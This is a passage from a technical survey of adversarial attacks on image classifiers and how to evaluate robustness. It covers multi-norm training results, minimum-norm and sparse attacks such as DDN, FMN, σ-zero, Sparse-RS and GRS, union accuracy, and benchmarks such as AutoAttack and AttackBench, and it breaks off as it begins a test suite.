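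*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds to RAMP a penalty on correlations between a network's weights. It compares the result with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using one network design and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under every attack in all three norms. The row for Tramèr and Boneh most likely refers to their worst-case loss. The first four rows use budgets of 2/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. The last four use 8/255, 1.5 and 12.

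| Method | Unaltered images | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT, smaller budgets | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, smaller budgets | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| RAMP, smaller budgets | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| RAMP with S2O, smaller budgets | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| E-AT, larger budgets | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
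| Tramèr and Boneh, larger budgets | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| RAMP, larger budgets | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S2O, larger budgets | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

In every row, the union accuracy is within 0.1 points of the lowest accuracy in any single norm. Nearly every image that survives the hardest attack also survives the others. The lowest accuracy is in l1 with the smaller budgets and in l2 with the larger ones, so the union accuracy depends heavily on the relative sizes of the budgets the evaluator chooses. The gains from S2O are small, at 0.8 and 0.4 points, and the table gives no range over repeated training runs.

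E-AT does as well as the others in l2 with the smaller budgets but falls about ten points behind with the larger ones. A linear classifier suggests why. Suppose it has a margin m and resists l1 changes up to A and l-infinity changes up to B, ignoring the limits on brightness. Then

A × (largest |wᵢ|) < m and B × (sum of all |wᵢ|) < m

The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest |wᵢ| times the sum of all |wᵢ|, so it is below m²/(AB). The smallest l2 distance, which is m divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, is therefore greater than √(AB). Resisting l1 and l-infinity changes guarantees an l2 distance of about 0.31 with the smaller budgets and 0.61 with the larger ones. The l2 attacks had budgets of 0.5 and 1.5, so the second exceeded the guaranteed distance by much more. Real networks aren't linear, but the l2 results follow the same pattern.

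Protection against several norms also lowers ordinary accuracy. For the same network design, Jin and colleagues report 82.4% on unaltered images after training against l-infinity alone at 8/255, and 88.8% after training against l2 alone at 0.5. RAMP at the larger budgets reached 74.4%, and its l-infinity robust accuracy was 43.4%, compared with 47.1% for the network trained against l-infinity alone. E-AT kept more ordinary accuracy than RAMP but had a much lower union accuracy.

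None of these multi-norm methods trains against l0, and none of the union accuracies includes it. A change to one colour pixel has an l1 length of at most 3, so a network that is robust to every l1 change up to 12 is also robust to every change to four pixels. The l1 budget gives no such guarantee for changes to more than four pixels.

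## How strong are the two attacks beside those of 2025 and 2026?

On small images, the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack still finds perturbations nearly as small as the smallest known, but later attacks find about equally small ones in a small fraction of the time. JSMA has fallen further behind. Newer l0 attacks can undo a change to a badly chosen pixel, and the most recent comparisons don't include JSMA.

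### An l2 attack without the constant c

The search for the constant c is the main reason that the Carlini-Wagner attack is slow. Rony and colleagues got rid of c. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), keeps a length ε alongside the change δ and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to a set length, and add it to δ.
2. If the current image already fools the network, make ε 5% smaller. Otherwise, make it 5% larger.
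3. Stretch or shrink δ until its length is exactly ε, then clip the pixels to the valid range and round them.

The attack uses the gradient only to set the direction of the change, and it lengthens or shortens the change based only on the label the network assigns. It returns the shortest change that fooled the network at any point.

In the two-pixel example, where the gap is 3 − 4a − 3b, the first gradient already points in the right direction, so DDN only has to find the length, 0.6. It starts with ε at 1 and raises it to 1.05, which fools the network. The length then falls by 5% per step until the twelfth step, when it reaches 0.597 and is too short to fool the network. After that, it alternates between slightly too short and slightly too long. Each 5% fall and 5% rise together shorten the length by 0.25%, so the successful lengths slowly shrink, reaching 0.601 by step 47. The Carlini-Wagner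 attack needed nine searches on the same problem.

The problems that led Carlini and Wagner to avoid cross-entropy don't affect DDN, because it uses the label to set the perturbation's length and rescales every gradient. But rescaling can't help if the gradient rounds to zero, so DDN should fail on a defensively distilled network unless its loss is based on logits.

The table gives the mean l2 distance for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The full Carlini-Wagner attack tried up to nine values of c. The short version used one fixed c, and Rony and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each dataset.

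| | Carlini-Wagner, full | Gradients computed per image | Carlini-Wagner, 100 iterations | DDN, 100 iterations | DDN, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 54,007 | 1.592 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.173 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.986 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

Every attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of images. With 1,000 iterations, DDN's distances were 2% longer than the full Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST, 4% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 23% shorter on ImageNet. In targeted attacks, the two attacks' distances were almost equal on MNIST, and the Carlini-Wagner attack's were about 2% shorter on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack's main weakness on small images is therefore speed. On ImageNet, its distances were also longer, even though it ran for 35 hours and DDN ran for under two.

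The Carlini-Wagner attack can perform much worse when it is cut short. When Rony and colleagues divided 100 iterations among four values of c, its mean l2 distance on ImageNet rose to 1.58, more than three times that of the full attack. A paper that reports a large Carlini-Wagner distance may therefore have run too few iterations.

The full attack can also miss nearby adversarial examples on a defended network. At an l2 budget of 1.5, 73.0% of digits survived it on the l-infinity-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, and 69.9% survived DDN. When Rony and colleagues took the best result for each digit from these two attacks and the older DeepFool, 67.3% survived, fewer than against any of the three alone.

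### The same idea in other norms

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended DDN to l0, l1 and l-infinity. DDN always rescales the change to length ε, which works badly in sparse norms because it restricts where the search can go. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) trims the change only if it exceeds ε. In l0, this means keeping the ε largest components of the change and setting the rest to zero.

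FMN also makes a better first guess of the distance to the boundary, by dividing the margin by the length of the gradient. In the two-pixel example, the margin is 3 and the gradient has length 5, so the first guess is 3 / 5 = 0.6, which is the exact distance. A real network isn't linear, so the attack then raises and lowers ε as DDN does, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Its loss is the difference between logits, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

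Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack, DDN and two other attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They gave every attack at least 1,000 forward passes and tuned each one's settings. They report that FMN clearly outperformed earlier attacks in l0, l1 and l-infinity, but was comparable with the best in l2.

### Rankings with a limit on queries

The developers of a new attack usually choose the networks, settings and number of iterations for its rivals. To make such comparisons fairer, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same networks with the same limit on queries, where each forward or backward pass counts as one query. Limiting iterations instead would be unfair because some attacks use several queries per iteration. They found five programming errors in existing attack code, and different implementations of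 the same attack gave significantly different results. Anyone who runs the Carlini-Wagner attack from a software library should therefore name the library.

Their score, optimality, measures how close an attack comes to the best result that any attack in the pool found for each image. It compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against budget:

optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

A is the area for the attack, A* is the area for the best results in the pool, and A₀ is the area if no attack succeeded. All three are measured up to the budget at which the pool's best results bring accuracy to zero. Suppose the best distances for two images are 0.2 and 1, and an attack finds 0.3 and 1. Then A = 0.65, A* = 0.6 and A₀ = 1, so the attack scores (1 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.875. A score of 1 means only that nothing else in the pool did better. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses these scores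 to choose attacks for robustness tests.

Scionis and colleagues built on the same score in 2026. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN and FMN, but neither the Carlini-Wagner attack nor JSMA. They limit each run to 1,000 queries, or about 500 iterations. A Carlini-Wagner run at its default settings can use 180,000 queries, so this limit would stop it before it finished testing its first value of c.

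Their selection procedure repeatedly gives queries to whichever attack improves the combined result most per query. For l2, it chose three attacks (Alma, PDGD and a minimum-norm version of PGD) and gave no queries to DDN or FMN. DDN could still be a strong attack, because an attack that finds the same examples as those already selected adds little. Alma and PDGD also use a penalty, much as Carlini and Wagner did, but they adjust its weight during a single run. This avoids restarting for each new c, which was the slow part of the original attack.

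### A smooth substitute for the pixel count

For l0, the Carlini-Wagner approach was to run the l2 attack many times and freeze pixels between runs. In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues replace the l0 count with a smooth function that gradient descent can minimise directly:

approximate count = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where δᵢ is the change to value i and σ is a small positive number. A value that hasn't changed adds 0, and a large change adds almost 1. With σ = 0.001, for example, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Flipping 32 pixels from black to white gives a total of about 32, while shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.05 gives 560.

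The function produces sparse changes because of its slope, which at σ = 0.001 is about 8 for a change of 0.05 and only 0.016 for a change of 0.5. Gradient descent therefore pushes small changes hard towards zero and barely shrinks large ones. The squared l2 distance has slopes of 0.1 and 1 at the same points, so it shrinks large changes more than small ones. The attack lowers the classification loss until the image fools the network, then lowers the count until the image stops fooling it, and repeats.

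*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi et al., 2025) uses a similar function, 1 − exp(−δᵢ²/2σ²), and shrinks σ in stages. At first, σ is large enough to make the function convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. As σ shrinks, the function gets closer to a true count of the changed colour channels. To count pixels instead, the paper sums the squares of a pixel's three changes inside the exponential.

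σ-zero did very well in the tests by Scionis and colleagues. Their procedure gave it 3,200 of the 4,000 queries in the smallest l0 ensemble and 8,500 of the 12,000 in the largest. But the pool had no attacks that need a fixed pixel budget, so σ-zero wasn't competing with the two described next.

### A learned mask and a random search

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, learns a score for each pixel and changes the k pixels with the highest scores, where k is the pixel limit. One version updates the amount of change only at the selected pixels, while the other updates it at every pixel, so that a pixel already has a useful value when the attack selects it. Neither version is stronger on every network.

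Sparse-RS uses no gradients. It picks k pixels at random and sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 1, also at random. At every step, it restores some of those pixels, changes the same number of others, and runs the network. It keeps the swap if the loss improves and otherwise undoes it. It swaps many pixels per step early on and one or two near the end. Croce and colleagues reported in 2020 that Sparse-RS outperformed every l0 attack they tested, including those with full access to the network.

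Sparse-PGD is stronger than Sparse-RS on XCiT-S12, the ImageNet transformer, but Sparse-RS is stronger on sTRADES, which Zhong and Liu trained against sparse-PGD.

Zhong and Liu therefore combined them in sparse-AutoAttack. It runs both versions of sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each. To save time, each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier attacks failed. The user has no settings to tune. Zhong and Liu left out several features of the original AutoAttack, including momentum and its adaptive step size, because they didn't help l0 attacks.

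### Do slopes predict what a full pixel change will do?

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests whether a pixel's slope predicts what happens when its value changes completely, as JSMA assumes. On 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks, it stops a search partway through, tries changing each remaining pixel to the colour the gradient favours, and measures the effect on the margin.

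Slopes predicted the size of the effect poorly. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was 0.10 to 0.28, so the predictions explained at most 8% of the variation. On ImageNet, the correlation ranged from −0.21 to 0.04.

JSMA needs only to rank pixels correctly, not to predict the size of their effects. But the rank correlations were no better, at 0.11 to 0.28 on the nine CIFAR-10 networks, zero on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and −0.17 to 0.12 on ImageNet. JSMA always picks the pixels it ranks highest. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, changing a pixel in the top 0.1% (about one per image) should have lowered the margin by 0.46 and 0.56 on average, but lowered it by only 0.07 and 0.11. On two of the ImageNet networks, changing these top-ranked pixels raised the margin slightly.

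Because of curvature, the slope is less reliable for predicting the effect of large pixel changes. If a pixel changes by v, the prediction can be wrong by up to λv²/2, where λ measures how quickly the slope changes. Raising v from 0.01 to 1 multiplies the predicted effect by 100 and the largest possible error by 10,000. The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack takes small steps and computes a new gradient after each one, so this error affects it much less than it affects JSMA.

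These measurements don't test JSMA itself, which scores pairs of pixels and aims at a particular class. The experiment measured single pixels on images that had so far resisted the attack, and it didn't use MNIST, where JSMA had its best-known results. Gradients may also be more useful early in the search. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's random swaps near the start, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often later.

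Gradients were often better at showing which pixels to remove. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between a changed pixel's predicted contribution and the true effect of restoring it was 0.43 to 0.65. The prediction is the pixel's change multiplied by its gradient, and the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack uses almost the same calculation to decide which pixels to freeze. This may partly explain why shrinking a set of pixels worked better than growing one, although the advantage was smaller and less consistent on CIFAR-10.

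### Checking each move

An attack can still use an unreliable slope if it checks the result. Suppose the margin is 3 and, based on the slopes, an attack expects changing pixel A to lower it by 2 and changing pixel B to lower it by 1. In fact, A raises it by 0.5 and B lowers it by 0.8. An attack that just picks the pixel with the largest expected drop changes A, which leaves a margin of 3.5, and if it works like JSMA, it can never change A back. An attack that checks the loss tries A, rejects it, then tries B and reaches 2.2, using one extra pass through the network.

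A calculation in the preprint shows that an attack can be much faster if it checks whether each change helps. In the example, an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and the attacker may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of those to be helpful. If the gradient gives no information and the attack accepts every move, it succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. If it swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements, it needs about 300 steps on average.

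Gradient-guided random search (GRS), the attack that the preprint proposes, is a version of Sparse-RS that uses the gradient for suggestions. It follows five rules:

- Keep a swap only if the true loss improves.
- Choose new pixels at random, with somewhat better odds for those with a high predicted effect.
- Choose pixels to restore in a similar way, but follow the predictions more closely.
- Set each colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the gradient.
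- Don't try the same pixel again until a swap has succeeded.

A pixel's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is how many standard deviations its score is above the average. GRS uses T = 4 to choose new pixels, so a pixel with z = 3 is about twice as likely to be chosen as an average one. It uses T = 1 to choose pixels to restore, which makes a pixel with z = 3 about 20 times as likely to be chosen. JSMA's rule of always taking the top score corresponds to a T of almost zero.

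Checking the loss was by far the most important rule. When GRS accepted every swap without checking the loss, robust accuracy rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with five pixels, for example, it rose from 6.0% to 17.5%. Dropping any other single rule raised it by at most four points.

### How GRS compares with the other l0 attacks

The table gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly under each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The sparse-PGD column gives the result for the better of its two versions.

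| Network and pixel limit | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-trained (Gowal), 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2-trained (Sehwag), 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
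| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50, 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12, 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 58.6% |

GRS beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one point of it on 17 of 18 main settings, all except the l2-trained network in the table. It was significantly stronger on eight settings and needed less than half of sparse-AutoAttack's maximum computation. But most of the differences are small, and the GRS developers ran the tests themselves. They tuned GRS on separate images, but partly on the same networks, and ran the final version only once on CIFAR-10. They also can't explain why GRS beats Sparse-RS on sTRADES, where the gradient's rankings are misleading.

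σ-zero looks much weaker here than in the tests by Scionis and colleagues, partly because the limit counts pixels while σ-zero minimises the number of colour values. Suppose that an attacker could succeed either by changing one channel in each of 25 pixels or by changing all three channels in 20. σ-zero would prefer the first option, with 25 values instead of 60, and would then fail a 20-pixel limit. On ImageNet, where the limit was 50 pixels, it was level with GRS on two of the five networks.

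The comparison includes neither JSMA nor the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack. The attack most similar to JSMA is GreedyPixel, which also changes pixels one after another and never revisits a choice. It did far worse than sparse-AutoAttack on every network. JSMA would probably do better than GreedyPixel because it recomputes its slopes after every round, whereas GreedyPixel takes its order from the unaltered image and, in this test, could change only the first k pixels in that order. Still, JSMA would have to do far better than GreedyPixel to match the newer attacks.

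### Uses for the older attacks

The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack is still useful for checking a faster attack. If a full run on a few dozen images finds much shorter distances than DDN or FMN, the faster attack has probably got stuck or has unsuitable settings. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it is also accurate enough to serve as a baseline if the evaluator runs the full search over c. On ImageNet, it takes more computation and finds longer distances, so there is little reason to use it except to reproduce earlier results.

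JSMA is no longer a reasonable way to estimate how many pixels an attacker needs to change. Its successes are still valid adversarial examples, so it is useful as a minimum standard. If a modern l0 attack needs more changes than JSMA on the same images, counted in the same units, it almost certainly has a bug or a bad setting. Both older attacks are also needed for comparisons with papers from the years when they were standard, because JSMA and GRS counts don't measure a network equally well.

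JSMA's saliency map is also used to explain attacks. Heshmati and colleagues use it to mark the parts of an image that most affect the target class, then calculate how much of a perturbation falls on them. This gives some indication of where an attack concentrates its changes, but the map relies on the same slopes, so it may mark pixels that would have little effect if they changed completely. JSMA is easier to justify as an attack on data such as lists of app features, where every change is a full step, although checking each addition against the true loss would probably improve it there too.

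## Which attacks should a robustness evaluation include?

A robustness evaluation needs strong attacks for every kind of change an attacker may make. An evaluation with only l2 attacks, even ten good ones, provides little evidence about robustness to changes in a few pixels. Using one weak attack in each norm covers more kinds of change but may miss most of the adversarial examples.

A robustness evaluation should include attacks in more than one norm, because a network that resists attacks in one norm can fail in another. On CIFAR-10, sTRADES, which was trained against pixel changes, classified 56% of images correctly when an attacker could change 20 pixels. When Scionis and colleagues attacked it in other norms, its accuracy was 7.4% at an l2 distance of 0.5 and zero at an l-infinity distance of 8/255. The four l2-trained networks in their study kept 70% to 77% accuracy at the same l2 distance,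 but l2-trained networks kept at most 11% in the 20-pixel test.

### Combining results image by image

Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly. An l2 attack fools it on images 1 to 4, and an l0 attack fools it on images 5 to 8. Each attack leaves six correct labels, so the average accuracy is 60%. But an attacker who can choose either kind of change succeeds on eight images, so the union accuracy is 20%.

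If the l0 attack had fooled the classifier on images 1 to 4 instead, the average would still be 60%, but the union accuracy would rise to 60%. Adding a third attack that fools the classifier on no images would raise the average to 73%, although the classifier would be no safer.

If accuracy is *a* under one attack and *b* under another, the union accuracy is at most the smaller of the two and at least *a* + *b* − 100%. If both accuracies are 60%, the union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. To find the exact figure, the evaluator has to record which images each attack breaks.

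When several attacks use the same norm, the evaluator can keep the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. Distances in different norms have different units, so an evaluator who combines norms has to set a separate distance budget for each.

### Averages in DEEPSEC and Generalist++

DEEPSEC, a platform from Ling and colleagues (2019), ran many attacks against many defences and compared the defences by their average results. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, points out that averaging this way assumes a very odd attacker, who picks a norm at random (l-infinity 50% of the time, l2 45% and l0 5%) and then a random attack from those studied in that norm. With these weights, a defence that stopped every l2 and l-infinity attack but no l0 attack would score 95%.

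On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC gave its highest average to a defence called NAT. Tests with stronger attacks had already shown that NAT was less accurate in every norm than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

Carlini found that the individual results were unreliable too, and taking the worst case over several attacks doesn't help if the attacks don't work properly. DEEPSEC created its adversarial examples on an undefended network and replayed them on the defended ones, so it never searched for weaknesses in the defences. Its version of JSMA succeeded 76% of the time, while the CleverHans library's version reached 95% with the same settings.

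DEEPSEC also tested two attacks on the same defence with different sets of images, 134 for the first attack and 1,000 for the second. It reported success rates of 39% and 16.3%, which makes the first attack look stronger, although the first fooled the network on about 52 images and the second on about 163.

Carlini also objects that DEEPSEC tested defences in norms for which their designers had claimed no protection. He doesn't rule out such tests, but wants evaluators to say when they go beyond the original claim. A poor l0 result for a defence designed for l-infinity is useful to anyone who plans to deploy the defence, but it doesn't refute the designers' claim.

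*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports a "Union" figure that is the average of accuracy under l-infinity attacks and accuracy under l2 attacks. For a small CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, these accuracies are 44.37% and 56.99%, which gives a "Union" of 50.68%. True union accuracy counts only the images classified correctly under both kinds of attack, so it cannot exceed 44.37%.

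This definition probably changes which method wins. On that network design, the version of their method that trains against both norms has accuracies of 46.24% and 65.09%, for an average of 55.67%, the highest in the comparison. RAMP, the earlier multi-norm method, has 48.32% and 55.57%, for an average of 51.95%. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, nearly every image that survived the hardest attack also survived the others. If that holds here, the true union accuracies are about 46% for the new method and 48% for RAMP, so RAMP would lead. On a larger network, the new method leads by either measure.

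### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is the standard set of attacks for testing robustness at a fixed budget. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR uses the same search with a loss based on logits.
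- FAB is a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and moves towards it.
- Square Attack is a random search that uses no gradients.

The loss in APGD-DLR is the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with the sign reversed. For logits of 8, 5 and 1, the ratio is 3/7, or 0.43. If defensive distillation multiplied the logits by 100, the ratio would be 300/700, which is still 0.43. APGD-DLR can therefore still find adversarial examples on a distilled network, where the gradient of cross-entropy may vanish. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can work even if every gradient is useless.

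A set of attacks can succeed on more images than its best member does alone, because the attacks fail on different images. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, compared the l1 version of AutoAttack with two single attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% of images and the better single attack on 96.2%, so the single attack left more than twice as many images correctly classified.

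RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published defences under l2 and l-infinity, with one budget per norm. AutoAttack can also test l1 but not l0, so a high rank on RobustBench is not direct evidence of robustness to changes in a few pixels. AutoAttack includes neither JSMA nor the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack, although the loss in APGD-DLR uses the same difference between logits as Carlini and Wagner's loss.

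AutoAttack's results also don't show whether other attacks would find more adversarial examples. An evaluator who measures a robust accuracy of 60% can't tell whether the defence is strong or all four attacks missed some adversarial examples.

### Choosing attacks under a query budget

AttackBench's optimality score addresses this problem by comparing an attack with the best results from a pool of attacks. But it scores attacks one at a time, so it doesn't measure how well they work together. Scionis and colleagues used the score to build ensembles of attacks for the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. They chose the attacks using 17 defences and tested the ensembles on 13 others.

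The table shows how many queries per image the paper's procedure gave each attack in l0 and l2, for total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000. APGDmin is the paper's minimum-norm version of the PGD variant in AutoAttack. PDPGD is related to PDGD, but sets small changes to zero as it searches.

| Norm and attack | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0, σ-zero | 3,200 | 5,900 | 8,500 |
| l0, PDPGD | 600 | 1,900 | 3,200 |
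| l0, FMN | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| l2, PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| l2, Alma | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| l2, APGDmin | 1,600 | 2,700 | 2,900 |

Many of these queries are for repeated runs of the same attack. In the smallest l0 ensemble, σ-zero gets 800 queries for its first run and 2,400 for restarts from random points. The larger ensembles add runs that target particular wrong labels, although any wrong label counts as a success.

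The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack and JSMA were not in the pool, so their absence doesn't show that they would have added nothing.

The next table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test defences. The first three columns of results count the defences on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last column gives the ensemble's robust accuracy minus AutoAttack's, on average, so a negative number means the ensemble was stronger.

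| Norm | Optimality, 4,000 queries | Optimality, 12,000 queries | Accuracy at the standard budget, 12,000 queries | Mean difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| l-infinity | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The l2 result is the clearest. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences. The exception was sTRADES, where both scored above 99.8%. AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries per image on these networks. It uses more on robust networks because more images survive its earlier attacks, so it has to run the later ones on them too.

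The optimality comparison is somewhat biased towards the ensembles, because the best-known distances come from the same pool as they do, while AutoAttack had to be scored from a curve drawn through results at ten budgets. The accuracy comparison is more direct. Its largest l2 gain was on an ImageNet network, which kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 1.5 points on any test network.

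Every attack in the ensembles' pool relies on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that their results are not reliable for defences that hide gradients or contain steps without usable ones. AutoAttack partly avoids this weakness. An evaluator can fix it in the ensembles by adding a random search such as Square Attack.

### Rankings change with the budget and the norm

In the same study, a CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks kept 70.3% accuracy at an l2 distance of 0.5, while one trained with MSD, the multi-norm method of Maini and colleagues, kept 58.9%. The MSD network becomes more accurate than the l-infinity one at larger distances. On ImageNet, each of the ten networks moved at least two places in the l-infinity ranking as the perturbation budget varied.

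Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing a budget by measuring the area under each network's robust accuracy curve. They divide it by the area for a hypothetical defence that matches the most robust network on every image. In l2, the MSD network scores 60.4% and the l-infinity-trained one 59.5%, although they are 11 points apart at the standard budget.

The area under the curve equals the mean distance needed to fool the network, counting images it already mislabels as zero. Like any mean, it hides how the distances vary. An evaluator who knows the largest distance an attacker can use should look at the curve around that distance instead.

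Rankings differ even more between norms. The table gives the places of five networks among the 20 tested on CIFAR-10.

| Training | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES (against l0) | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| MSD (against l1, l2 and l-infinity) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Against l1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Against l2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Against l-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

### Can an l1 attack replace an l0 attack?

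Attacks in l1 tend to change relatively few values by large amounts, so an evaluator might hope to use the l1 version of AutoAttack instead of an l0 test.

Robustness in l1 does guarantee some robustness in l0, but at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 12 the guarantee covers only four colour pixels.

A successful l1 attack doesn't show that changing only a few pixels would work. Shirian and colleagues limited how far l1 attacks could change each value while keeping the total l1 budget the same. They tested three attacks on undefended networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in 18 combinations. In every combination, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate when no value could change by more than 32/255.

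In one of these tests on CIFAR-10, the l1 budget was 4, enough to change four values completely. When each value could change by at most 16/255, the attack had to change at least 64 values to use the whole budget. It still succeeded on 92.7% of images, compared with 96.0% without the per-value limit.

Shirian and colleagues also measured how many values a perturbation effectively changes, by dividing the square of its l1 length by the square of its l2 length. If 32 values change equally and the rest stay the same, the result is 32. On an ImageNet network, limiting each value's change to 4/255 raised the median result from about 215 to 1,770 for perturbations with the same l1 length. Undefended networks are therefore vulnerable to l1 attacks that spread their changes widely.

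The results differed on two networks adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks, where every limit the study tried reduced the main l1 attack's success by more than 5%. This makes sense because such training makes a network more resistant to small changes to each value, so an attacker needs larger ones. An l1 attack may be a better substitute for an l0 attack on these networks, but the study's main experiments included no l0 attacks for comparison.

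The l0 and l1 rankings from Scionis and colleagues have a rank correlation of 0.93 among the 18 CIFAR-10 networks without l0 training, so either would give a similar order. But the two l0-trained networks, sTRADES and sAT, come first and fourth in l0 and only 18th and 19th in l1. At an l1 budget of 12, sTRADES has 0.3% accuracy. An l1 test would therefore miss the l0 robustness that these two defences provide.

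Clipping finished adversarial examples to fit a new limit can greatly understate how often an attack would succeed if it enforced that limit during its search. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues clipped the changes from a finished l1 attack to 16/255, and only 3.8% of the examples still worked. When they enforced the same limit during the search, the attack succeeded 91.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues used a similar clipping test to argue for feature squeezing, so their reported attack success rate of 1% or less could be far too low.

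### Which attack is best depends on the context

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, broke eight well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss, the saliency map and the optimiser. They combined these parts in every possible way to make 576 attacks, 192 for each of the l0, l2 and l-infinity norms. They tested them on seven datasets covering images, phishing websites, network intrusions and malware.

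No single attack was the best at every budget. The rankings depended heavily on the data, the norm and whether the network had adversarial training. Some tests also took computing time into account, because an attack that takes days is of little use to someone who has to act quickly.

One study ranked attacks on MNIST by the budget needed to bring accuracy below 1%. JSMA ranked about 30th among the l0 attacks, and the best one needed a 41% smaller budget. Replacing JSMA's saliency map with another one, or removing it, almost always improved the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack ranked 69th in l2, and the best attack needed half its budget. The study used rebuilt versions of these attacks, and its JSMA has no target label and scores single features instead of pairs, so these rankings may not apply to the originals.

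The choice of measure also affects the ranking. DeepFool and FAB reduced accuracy faster than the other l2 attacks at small budgets, but they never brought it below 1%, so they ranked behind every attack that did. Sheatsley and colleagues still considered them clearly superior based on the attacks' curves.

A standard way to improve attacks in one norm can weaken them in another. Starting from a random point often helps PGD, but the l0 attacks that started this way performed badly because the random start immediately changed most of the pixels. Random restarts did help σ-zero in the l0 ensembles, probably because σ-zero can undo unnecessary changes. An evaluator should therefore try several attacks on the system being tested, and not assume that the best attack on MNIST will also be the best on malware.

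### A suite for an image classifier

Suppose a company wants to test a classifier for colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. It expects some attackers to add faint noise and others to alter a few pixels. A reasonable suite would be:

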